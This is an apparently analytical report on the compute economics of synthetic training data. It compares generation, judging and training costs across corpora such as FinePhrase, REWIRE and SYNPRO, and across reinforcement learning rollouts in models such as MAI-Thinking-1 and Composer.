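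### When judging costs more than writing

The formula includes grading in k, where it is easy to overlook. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) at the Georgia Institute of Technology recorded grading separately. They wanted to know whether a fixed post-training budget is better spent on human or synthetic preference data (pairs of answers with the better one labeled).

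An 8B model wrote conversations in the voices of randomly chosen characters and ended each with two candidate answers. A 32B model then judged which answer was better. Because a single judgement can be erratic, it judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the team took the majority.

At commercial prices per token, generating roughly 106,000 helpfulness conversations cost $15.56. Judging them cost $1,052.67, or 98.5 per cent of the total. For a second dataset, of summaries, generation cost $12.64 and judging cost $2,111.78.

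Judging took so much compute because the judge had four times as many parameters as the generator and read every conversation 32 times. It also wrote about 390 tokens for each vote, while the generator wrote only about 220 for the entire conversation. With the judge's tokens weighted by its size, k is about 400. An 8B student that trained once on each generated token would use less than a hundredth of the compute used to generate and label the data. The students in the study made several passes over the data, so the gap was smaller, but training still took less compute.

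Most of this spending made little difference to the labels, because on average 92 per cent of the votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority. A single vote per pair would usually have given the same label and would have cost about $33 in total, still twice the cost of writing.

Even with 32 votes, a finished synthetic helpfulness pair cost about one cent, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labelled pair. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and had another model compare their answers with reference answers. Most of the benefit of the synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the results levelled off or got worse. Human data caught up on helpfulness for only two of the three models, after about $13,000 of spending, and never caught up on summaries.

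Grading also takes a lot of compute when the grader writes long explanations. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) used models to score 20.8 million samples and rewrite the same number. Scoring took an estimated 19,477 H100-hours and rewriting 23,703. The grader wrote an average of 1,271 tokens per sample, compared with 1,819 for the average rewrite. Both estimates add reading time to writing time. If the chips did both at once, as inference software normally does, the true figures would be lower, perhaps by as much as half.

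Projects that make small amounts of data for fine-tuning have the highest ratios of generation compute to training compute. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) used three models to generate sets of 20,000 examples that teach a model to use an unfamiliar software library. Generation took 15.4 to 27.2 hours on eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, depending on the model. Fine-tuning on the results took 33 to 42 minutes on two chips. Generation therefore took roughly 90 to 200 times as many chip-hours as training. The model that was best at using the library beforehand also finished generating first, possibly because more of its attempts passed the checks.

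### Larger corpora

Niklaus and colleagues used the results of their experiments to build FinePhrase, a public corpus of 486 billion tokens. SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, rewrote web pages in four formats (math problems, tables, tutorials, and lists of questions and answers). It generated about 9,200 tokens per second per chip on 100 H100 chips, with speculative decoding of up to 32 tokens at a time. Generating the whole corpus took about 14,700 H100-hours.

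They compare this with the compute reported for three earlier corpora, including REWIRE and Cosmopedia. For REWIRE, described in *Recycling the Web* by Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), a 70B Llama model rewrote web documents that quality filters would mostly have discarded. Hugging Face generated Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-like material, with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 13 billion active parameters. The table uses Pleias's later figure for SYNTH, which is higher than the 4,000 hours in that comparison. The table's last two columns apply Denain and Wu's prices and peak speed.

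| Corpus | Generator's active parameters | Tokens written | H100-hours | Tokens per H100-hour | Cost at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour | Share of peak speed, counting only written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 1.7 billion | 486 billion | 14,700 | 33 million | $22,000 to $44,000 | 3% |
| SYNTH | 12 billion | 80 billion | 6,145 | 13 million | $9,000 to $18,000 | 9% |
| Cosmopedia | 13 billion | 25 billion | over 10,000 | under 2.5 million | over $15,000 | under 2% |
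| REWIRE | 70 billion | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 1.1 million | $530,000 to $1,060,000 | 4% |

FinePhrase's generator is 41 times smaller than REWIRE's and generated about 30 times as many tokens per hour, so generator size explains nearly all of the difference in compute. SYNTH's generators were more than five times as fast as Cosmopedia's despite having about the same number of active parameters, so size does not explain that difference. Likely reasons are better inference software and the memory needed for Cosmopedia's generator, Mixtral, since an H100 has to hold all of its experts while using only a few at a time.

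The last column understates utilisation because it leaves out the compute used to read the input. A model that rephrases pages processes two or three tokens for each one it writes, so including that compute would put FinePhrase and REWIRE at around 10 per cent. That is well above the 1 per cent that Sardana and colleagues assumed for generation, but below the 16 to 40 per cent of the training runs above.

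Whether generating a dataset takes more compute than training on it depends partly on the model being trained. At the speed reported in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 3B model would need about 6,100 chip-hours to train once on as many tokens as FinePhrase contains. Generating FinePhrase took about 2.4 times as many. An 8B model would need about 42,000 chip-hours at the speed of Meta's Llama 3 run, nearly three times as many as generation took. Generating REWIRE took ten times as many chip-hours as an 8B model would need to train on it.

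The true ratio for REWIRE is higher if the developer filters as strictly as Nguyen and colleagues did. They rewrote a whole pool of documents and kept only the tenth that a small classifier rated best, so a was 0.1. For their 7B student, the pool held 345 billion tokens. If the rewritten documents were about as long as the originals, the generator used roughly 10²³ FLOP, or 17 times the compute of the student's training run. For their 1B student, the multiple was more than 100. The prompt also made the generator reason about each document before rewriting it, which would increase both multiples.

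The rewritten text raised the 7B student's average score on 22 tasks by 2.5 percentage points over training on the best web text alone. Doubling the pool of web text raised it by only 0.5 points. A developer that could instead use the same compute to train a larger model would almost certainly gain more. Using this much compute to generate data therefore makes sense only for research, for a developer that has run out of good text, or for a corpus that many models will use.

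Generator size matters even more at the corpus sizes recent large models use. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large. At FinePhrase's speed, generating 8 trillion tokens would take about 240,000 H100-hours and cost between $0.4 million and $0.7 million. At REWIRE's speed, it would take 7 million H100-hours and cost between $11 million and $21 million.

### Why frontier developers may differ

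The students in all these projects were small, from 56 million to 8 billion parameters. In most of the projects, the generators were about as large as the students or larger, which raises R. Frontier developers train much larger students, and small generators are good enough for pretraining data, so their R for that data should be much lower than SYNTH's or REWIRE's.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 40 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, 8 trillion of them rephrased by a 12B generator. R is (12/120) × 2.8, or 0.28. Generated text makes up 40 per cent of the corpus, so generation adds about 11 per cent to the compute for pretraining. If generation uses the chips a third as fully as training does, it adds about a third to the chip-hours. A generator as large as the model being trained would add 37 per cent to the compute and, if it also used the chips a third as fully,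 would take slightly more chip time than training.

Other differences push the ratio up. Frontier developers need data for long programming tasks, difficult mathematics and work with tools. The generator's quality matters more for these than for rephrasing, so developers are likely to use their strongest models, sample many attempts and reject most of them. On the illustrative figures used earlier, recording an agent session requires processing about 12 tokens for each token kept, so a generator of the student's size has an R of 4. At that ratio, generating the 70 billion tokens that Nvidia used in post-training Nemotron 3 Ultra would take only about 1.4 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain on 20 trillion tokens. Generating five trillion such tokens would take as much compute as the entire pretraining run.

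A large company's tokens may also be cheaper than those in the table, because it may own its chips, write its own inference software and generate data during idle hours at night. But it runs many more experiments. SYNTH's developers spent at least three quarters as many hours on trial generations as on the final corpus, and a company that tests hundreds of prompts and generators before each release could use several times as much compute on trials as on the final data.

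## Reinforcement learning as data generation

In reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, a model generates its own training data. It writes rollouts, or attempts at tasks, and trains on them as the run goes on.

### The training loop

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a cycle that repeats for each batch of tasks:

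1. The software draws a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or faults in a program.
2. The current model writes several rollouts for each task. A rollout may contain reasoning, calls to tools and the results that come back.
3. A checker scores every rollout. It may compare the answer with a known one, run tests on a program, or be another model that judges the text.
4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the better rollouts and less likely to write the worse ones.
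5. The software copies the new parameters to the chips that write rollouts, and the next batch begins.

A common version of step 4 compares each rollout only with the others for the same task, by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 32 of 128 rollouts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. Each right rollout gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 128 are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took just as much compute.

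Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report on a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, describes two filters that limit this waste. The model first attempts each task 16 times, and the task is kept only if between 5 and 80 per cent of the attempts succeed. The model then generates 128 more rollouts and trains on them only if between 10 and 80 per cent are correct. If half the tasks fail the first test and the rest pass both, the model generates 160 rollouts for every 128 it trains on, compared with 256 without the first test.

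Developers usually discard rollouts after use because each update changes the model, and the next update needs to correct what the new version would write. Microsoft AI sends new parameters to the chips that write rollouts after every five updates and discards any rollout from a version more than eight transfers old. To keep rollouts fresh, the software company Cursor lets its chips switch to newer parameters in the middle of a rollout and never trains the model on the same prompt twice, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

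### Whether rollouts are synthetic data

Rollouts are synthetic data because they are text generated for training. Reinforcement learning also resembles the rejection sampling that Meta used for Llama 3, except that the model learns from its failures as well as its successes.

The argument against calling rollouts synthetic data is that they do not exist before training begins. A developer can store a corpus such as SYNTH and train many models on it, but a rollout seems useful only to the version of the model that generated it.

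In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every rollout from a 1,000-step run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then went back to the starting model and repeated the same updates on the saved text. In this second run, accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. Tiny numerical differences between the two runs are one possible cause. Once the second model differs at all from the one that wrote the text, subtracting the average score tends to push the two further apart.

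The team then ignored the scores and trained the starting model to predict the saved text token by token, as in pretraining. A single pass in the original order reproduced the learning curve to within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. Repeated training on the last batch alone, 0.1 per cent of the rollouts, nearly matched the finished model's performance. On a set of logic puzzles, it cut the starting model's gap to the finished one from 71.9 points to 0.9. Sheng and colleagues concluded that much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers, and much less into learning them.

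These were small models, and an even smaller one needed the last 50 batches. Microsoft AI used the same effect at a much larger scale. When a run collapsed, or a better pretrained model became available, the company trained the new starting model on about a million saved rollouts and continued from there. Rollouts from several late stages of a run worked better than new ones from the final model, possibly because they were more varied. Microsoft AI also trained three specialist models, for science and mathematics, for programming with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, and used their rollouts to combine them into one model.

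The argument that rollouts cannot be stored therefore applies only to the reinforcement learning updates. From here on, rollouts count as synthetic data, but their compute appears under reinforcement learning, separately from the compute for corpora that a developer generates in advance.

### The cost of writing rollouts

Writing a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N. If the model trains once on every token it writes, writing accounts for 2N of 8N, or 25 per cent of the FLOP. Tool results barely change this share, because the model processes them during both writing and training. This assumes that the software stores its intermediate results between steps and reuses them, which it could do for 97 to 98 per cent of the prompt in Microsoft AI's runs with tools.

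Writing takes a larger share of chip time, because generation uses chips less fully than training does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it reaches one fifth of training's utilisation. Writing a token then occupies a chip for as long as 10N FLOP of training would, compared with 6N for learning, so writing takes 10/16 of the chip time, or about 62 per cent. More generally, writing takes

1 / (1 + 3au)

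of the chip time, where a is the acceptance rate and u is generation's utilisation as a fraction of training's.

| Utilisation in writing compared with learning | Chip time spent writing, every token used | Chip time spent writing, half the tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 40% |
| One half | 40% | 57% |
| One fifth | 62% | 77% |
| One tenth | 77% | 87% |

Measured shares cover most of this range. Gholipour and colleagues found that generating rollouts took 49 per cent of each step's time, or 58 per cent when the model reasoned at greater length. They cite earlier measurements of about 70, 85 and over 90 per cent. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 per cent for a programming model and 91 per cent for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95 per cent with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. Chips with shorter rollouts are idle for part of this time, because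 in these runs the update cannot begin until the longest rollout is finished.

Microsoft AI avoids this wait by generating rollouts on some chips while training the model on others. In its largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of 4,864 chips, or 84 per cent, generated rollouts. If their utilisation was one fifth that of the other 768, they did slightly more than half of the arithmetic, and the model would have trained on about a third of the tokens it processed during generation.

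### How large reinforcement learning has become

Until about September 2024, developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then brought large gains in OpenAI's o1 and similar models. Tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it added only about 2 per cent to the total because post-training had used about 1 per cent.

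In a joint article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that o1's reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, the model on which they think o1 was based. For R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, they estimated that reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 training steps. They also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of total training compute.

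#### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier generation had used more than the one before. To explain why, it gave illustrative figures: a developer could spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training methods, or reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer post-training methods.

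According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and perhaps enough suitable tasks. Each experiment takes more compute with a larger model. Competition, especially from Anthropic in programming, also gave OpenAI reason to avoid a long delay.

GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that training had become mostly inference. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training accounts for only an eleventh of the spending. The comparison with GPT-4.5 also covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

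Epoch AI expected this arrangement to be temporary. Once post-training uses a large share of training compute, tripling it takes almost as much compute as tripling everything, so its rapid growth could not last much more than a year. Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The steep fall in the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models during 2026 fits that forecast, although better data or algorithms could also explain it.

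#### Cursor's models

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports the clearest published case of post-training using more compute than pretraining. Cursor trained Composer 1.5, a programming model, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model.

Cursor's Composer 2.5, from May 2026, is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by Moonshot. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a Cursor graphic in which Cursor's own training accounts for about 85 per cent of the model's total compute. Reinforcement learning's share would be lower if Cursor first pretrained the model further on code, as it did with Composer 2. The ratio may not apply to companies that build general models from scratch, because Cursor specialises in programming, where tests make answers easy to score.

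#### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI set out to build a reasoning model without distilling other companies' models. It pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human text, excluded synthetic data and tried to remove model-written pages. Reinforcement learning then started from a model that had never trained on reasoning traces. Microsoft AI argues that abilities copied from another model are less robust and harder to steer over a long run, but it does not test this by comparing its model with a distilled version.

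On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the model scored 52.8 per cent, close to the 53.4 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, it scored 46.0 per cent, against 65.4 per cent for Opus 4.6. Microsoft AI had not trained it on tasks designed for terminals. These results show that long reinforcement learning can produce a competitive model without a stronger teacher, at least in the areas the training covers.

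Models still made much of the training material. Microsoft AI began with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub, a public site for sharing software, and used model agents to build a working test environment for each suitable one. Of these environments, 265,617 passed all the technical checks. Models also wrote more than 130,000 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking.

The published settings allow a rough comparison with pretraining. Pretraining, including a further stage of 3.55 trillion tokens, took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Each reinforcement learning update used a batch of 7,040 sequences. If each sequence held 128,000 tokens, the final limit on rollout length, learning from one batch would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, learning would match pretraining after about 37,000 updates. If writing the sequences took as many FLOP as learning from them,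 the two together would match pretraining after about 18,000.

Microsoft AI describes runs of many thousands of updates, which started with a limit of 8,000 tokens. A single run therefore probably took fewer FLOP than pretraining, but it could have taken similar chip time because most of the chips were generating text. With the chips divided as in the largest job, about 6,000 full-length updates would take as many chip-hours as pretraining, if the chips computing the updates ran at the same utilisation as in pretraining.

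#### The models of 2026

In January 2026, AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) of the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that the leading companies were concentrating on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. Few public figures are available for those companies' models. Kaplan stated that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) attributes to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic a clarification that this figure includes post-training. The statement therefore puts an upper limit on total compute for most of those models, but it does not show how Anthropic divided that compute between pre-training and post-training.

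Benchmark scores show that post-training matters for Claude as well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet with almost the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Further growth in reinforcement learning may become less productive as tasks get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that tasks at the limit of o3's ability, which take a person about an hour and a half, may need a million output tokens per attempt. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, so the model would get at most one bit per million tokens. This doesn't determine how much the model learns, because one bit about a useful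 strategy can be worth more than many bits about ordinary text. Epoch AI considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning limited and thinks its compute efficiency has probably improved substantially since o1 and o3.

### How much of training is now inference

Zuckerberg predicted that training would become more like inference, and by chip count this has come true for reinforcement learning. Whether it is true of a whole training run depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer does. The table applies the illustrative figure of one fifth to the published estimates, assuming that the model trains on every token it writes and that all post-training is reinforcement learning.

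| Model | Reinforcement learning FLOP ÷ pretraining FLOP | Share of total FLOP spent writing | Share of total chip time spent writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | under 0.1 | under 2% | under 10% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 0.2 | 4% | 18% |
| Composer 1.5 | over 1 | over 12% | over 42% |
| Composer 2.5 | at most 5.7 | at most 21% | at most 57% |

On these assumptions, generating rollouts takes half of all chip time once reinforcement learning uses twice the FLOP of pretraining. If the model trains on only half of the tokens it generates, generation's share of chip time for Composer 1.5 rises to about 56 per cent. When the model trains on every token, generation can never take more than a quarter of the FLOP, so the shift towards generation looks much smaller in FLOP than in chip-hours.

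Zuckerberg was also discussing whether developers could spread the work over several sites. Rollouts suit this less well than ordinary synthetic text, because the chips that generate them need new parameters throughout the run. MAI-Thinking-1 has 962 billion parameters in total, so at two bytes each, every transfer is about 1.9 terabytes for each copy of the model. Microsoft AI tolerated rollouts up to 40 updates old, which leaves some room for delay, but a distant site would still need a fast connection. A site that rephrases web pages can use the same generator for weeks.

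## How far generated text can replace human text

A developer that rephrases web pages or records rollouts turns compute into training text. The case for relying on this as human text runs short has three premises:

1. Training on more tokens makes models better.
2. Human text is limited.
3. Models can write text that is useful for training.

If all three conditions hold, a developer can keep improving models by using inference to generate more training data. The Llama 3 results support the first condition, though at a fixed model size each further gain takes more tokens than the last.

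### The stock of human text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, 30 times as many as the largest training corpora then known. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for existing crawls or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. A developer training compute-optimally on 30 times the tokens would also use 30 times the parameters, and so 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute was growing fourfold a year, so it would reach that level in about five years.

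Epoch AI's headline range is higher, at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, because it counts "effective" tokens, which include images, video and repeated passes over the same material. For the upper end, Epoch AI starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It doubles that stock by 2030, discards 80 per cent as low quality and assumes a model trains on the rest ten times. About 0.8 quadrillion of the resulting tokens, or 3 per cent, are distinct human text. The range excludes synthetic data.

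Overtraining brings the limit much closer. If 80 per cent of today's 500 trillion tokens are unsuitable, 100 trillion remain, about three times the human text on which Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 5 trillion parameters. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, which is within the range Patel and Han describe for frontier models, it is enough for only 100 billion active parameters. That run would use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's largest Llama 3 run.

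People who build these models disagree about how near the limit is. Tramel quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in December 2024 that pretraining in its current form would end because there is "but one internet". Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, said in a 2026 interview that the field had not quite hit a data wall (transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). He thought synthetic data could work well where data is limited, but did not discuss OpenAI's own methods.

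### Repeating the same text

Training on the same text again takes the least compute of any substitute for new text, because it requires no inference. A model doesn't learn everything from a document the first time, but after several passes it starts to memorise particular documents instead of learning general patterns. According to Tramel, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repetition degrades dense models after about four passes. For mixture-of-experts models the limit is closer to two, because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens and overfits sooner.

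Later experiments suggest that there is no universal number:

- *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that the best number of repeats rises with the total training tokens and falls as the pool of distinct text grows. Smaller models tolerate more repetition.
- The type of text also matters. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeated mathematics could largely replace new mathematics, whereas results on Wikipedia text worsened sharply beyond two repeats.
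- Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that the best count for a small model may not suit a larger one. Cutting the repeats of a mathematical corpus from sixteen to eight improved a 520-million-parameter model while using fewer tokens.

Careless repetition also wastes compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes training runs in which duplicated documents made up a tenth of the tokens. In the worst case, the largest model's loss was no better than it would have reached with two thirds of the compute and no duplicates.

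### What a generator can add

A generator computes its output from its parameters and its prompt, so any fact it states correctly comes from its training data or the prompt, or follows from them. If a page gives California's electricity output for 2019, a rephrased version can't supply the figure for 2020 unless the generator got it from its training data. If the generator was trained on the same web pages that the student model will be trained on, rephrasing them adds no new facts. A generator from another company may have been trained on facts that the student's corpus lacks, and its text then passes them on to the student, which is called distillation.

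A generator can still put facts into a form that a student learns from more easily. Tramel cites an experiment in which a model restated facts as timelines, concept maps and memory aids. An 8B model trained on this material matched Llama 3.1 405B at recalling obscure facts.

He also gives figures for *BeyondWeb*. An 8B student needed 23.2 billion tokens of its text to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public web corpus. With a 3B generator, generation and training together took 14 per cent of the compute of the RedPajama run, or about 16 per cent if the generator also read an equal number of source tokens, which the first figure leaves out. Part of the gain probably comes from better source pages, since RedPajama is lightly filtered. Comparing kinds of generated text gives better evidence of the effect of form. Students scored 46.2 per cent when the generator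 continued existing text, 46.7 with summaries and 50.4 with *BeyondWeb*'s mixture of formats.

Generated text can also spell out reasoning that web text leaves implicit. In another experiment Tramel cites, researchers trained an 8B model on a trillion tokens, a fifth of which were worked reasoning in mathematics, science and code. Its programming score rose from 40.9 to 49.9 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it scored 32.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, compared with 13.2 per cent without the reasoning data.

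Checking generated text, as Meta did by testing generated code, adds information from outside the generator, so the text a developer keeps can be better than the generator's average output. Epoch AI bases its case for turning compute into data on such checks, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

Epoch AI's calculation assumes a student with ten times the generator's training compute, and so about 3.2 times its parameters. Reasoning step by step improves the generator's output about as much as ten times the training compute would, and takes ten times the inference compute. R, the ratio of generation to training compute, is then (1/3.2)/3 × 10, or about 1, so synthetic data would double the compute needed to make the model. Epoch AI called this very speculative, and noted that if the checks on the data are imperfect, quality may stop improving no matter how much a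 developer generates.

### Model collapse

Training on generated text can also destroy information. In a 2024 *Nature* paper that Tramel summarises, Shumailov and colleagues trained a succession of models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappeared and the outputs grew more alike.

Sampling alone can cause such a loss. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain subject, and each new model trains on a million documents generated by its predecessor. Even if the predecessor reproduces that frequency exactly, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the million documents mentions the subject. The subject is then missing from the next model's training data, and no later model in the chain can recover it.

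The standard reply, which Tramel attributes to Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), is that collapse doesn't occur when developers keep the human data and add generated text to it. The rare documents stay in the corpus, so every new model trains on them. Companies' practice is much closer to this than to replacing the human data. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly on the output of its earlier models, which makes a chain of generations, but the corpus also included human text.

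Keeping the human data prevents a runaway decline, but it does not guarantee that the generated text helps. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes tests on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Models trained on mixtures that were 30, 60 or 90 per cent synthetic had a persistently higher loss than a model trained on human text alone, especially at the larger shares. In a second test, where every model trained on the same amount of human text after the synthetic text, high-quality synthetic text lowered the loss and low-quality text raised it.

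### The exchange rate

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted an exchange rate between human tokens and tokens derived from them. They added one quantity to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of distinct human tokens and D′ is the number of extra tokens, either repeats or paraphrases. The exchange rate η is 1 if an extra token is worth as much as a new human one and 0 if it is worth nothing. The team trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion human tokens and 120 billion extra ones. They generated the paraphrases with SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

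The rate falls as the volume grows. If r is D′/D, the fitted formula is

η = (R*/r) · (1 − e^(−r/R*))

However many generated tokens (D′) are added, together they are worth at most R* times the human corpus. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion human tokens, the fitted constants give an R* of about 0.7 for paraphrases. The first 12 billion paraphrased tokens are then worth an average of about 0.54 human tokens each, and with 120 billion the average falls to 0.07.

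Muennighoff and colleagues had treated the ceiling as constant. Qin and colleagues found that it falls as models grow and as human tokens per parameter increase. Their constants imply these ceilings at 20 human tokens per parameter:

| Model parameters | Most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the human corpus | Most that paraphrasing can add |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
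| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

This evidence suggests that paraphrasing is nearly worthless for models of 7 billion parameters or more, but that is an extrapolation from runs that used only one paraphrasing model and trained models less than a tenth of that size.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained 22B models with 10²² FLOP on educational web pages, using SmolLM2's rewrites for some of the tokens. Average loss across 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte for the model with 32 per cent rewrites and 1.061 for the one trained on human text alone.

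The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 22B models had plenty of human text available and were trained on only about 3.5 tokens per parameter, so the experiment did not test a shortage of human text. A third of the average gain came from one source, a collection of programming languages, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On Wikipedia the loss fell only from 0.726 to 0.716, and on a general web corpus it did not fall. SmolLM2 was trained on far more code than the web pages contained, so its rewrites may have contained knowledge that the human corpus lacked.

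Roberts and colleagues' second experiment is a better test of scarcity, and is close to the case Patel asked Zuckerberg about, in which a model trains on its own output. They limited human text to 5 billion tokens and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model's rewriter was the same size as the model and had pretrained on the same 5 billion tokens. The team taught the rewriter to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's rewrites of 1,000 documents.

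The best mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best run on human text alone at every size, even with the generation compute included. Repeating the human text stopped helping after about three passes. But on question answering, the 3B model did better without rewrites until the compute budget exceeded six passes. That model had fewer than two distinct human tokens per parameter, a far worse shortage than frontier developers face. The experiment covered only one round of rewriting, and some of the rewrites contained arithmetic mistakes and invented details.

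### SYNPRO

The strongest published gains over repetition come from SYNPRO, which Yu and Xiong introduced in May 2026. They train the generator to write what the student model has yet to learn, instead of relying on prompts. Their students had 400 million to 2 billion parameters and, in the main experiments, received a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text.

The generator starts as an open 1B model that either rephrases a document or reformats it, for example as a question and answer. The process then repeats three steps:

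1. The student trains on the human and generated text until its loss on a reference set stops improving. The reference set is FLAN, a public collection of instructions and answers.
2. Yu and Xiong update the generator by reinforcement learning, with rewards for quality, faithfulness and influence.
3. The updated generator rewrites the human corpus, and the new text joins the training pool.

A small model scores quality. To test faithfulness, the software checks that rephrased text keeps the meaning and structure of its source and is at most a quarter longer, and a separate model judges whether reformatted text agrees with its source.

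Influence carries three times the weight of each of the other rewards. The software measures the student's loss on a generated text before and after the student trains briefly on the reference set. If the loss falls, training on the text and training on the reference set have similar effects, and the fall is approximately proportional to how much training on the text would improve the student's performance on the reference set. This shortcut needs only two forward passes for each text.

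The table gives average scores on nine question-answering and language tests. "Distinct human text" means a single pass over new human text with as many tokens as the SYNPRO student processed. The last column shows how much distinct human text it would take to match each method's score.

| Student | Human tokens available | Repetition | SYNPRO | Distinct human text | SYNPRO's effective tokens ÷ repetition's |
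|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 5.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 3.4 |

The comparison with distinct human text somewhat overstates SYNPRO's performance, because much of its output is in question-and-answer form, like many of the tests, and the influence reward favours text that resembles FLAN's instructions. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most likely continuation of a passage, the 1.1B student scored 49.2 with SYNPRO and 52.6 with distinct human text. There is stronger evidence for the gain over repetition, because SYNPRO also lowered the loss on three collections of ordinary text that the student had not seen.

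Training the generator with reinforcement learning accounted for much of the benefit. For the 400-million-parameter student, the same two operations without reinforcement learning gave 2.1 times as many effective tokens as repetition, compared with 5.2 times with it. When Yu and Xiong started the generator from the student's own weights, they reached 4.8 times, so most of the gain did not depend on a generator with outside knowledge, although the models that scored its output did come from outside.

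For the 1.1-billion-parameter student, the project took 614 H100-hours, with 29 (4.7 per cent) to train the generator, 89 (14.5 per cent) to generate text and 496 (80.8 per cent) to pretrain the student. For the 400-million-parameter student, the shares are 11.8, 14.9 and 73.3 per cent. Generation takes a small share of the compute here because the student trains on each text many times. For every 2.2 billion human tokens, producing the synthetic text takes about 30 H100-hours, and one training pass over that many tokens takes 19.

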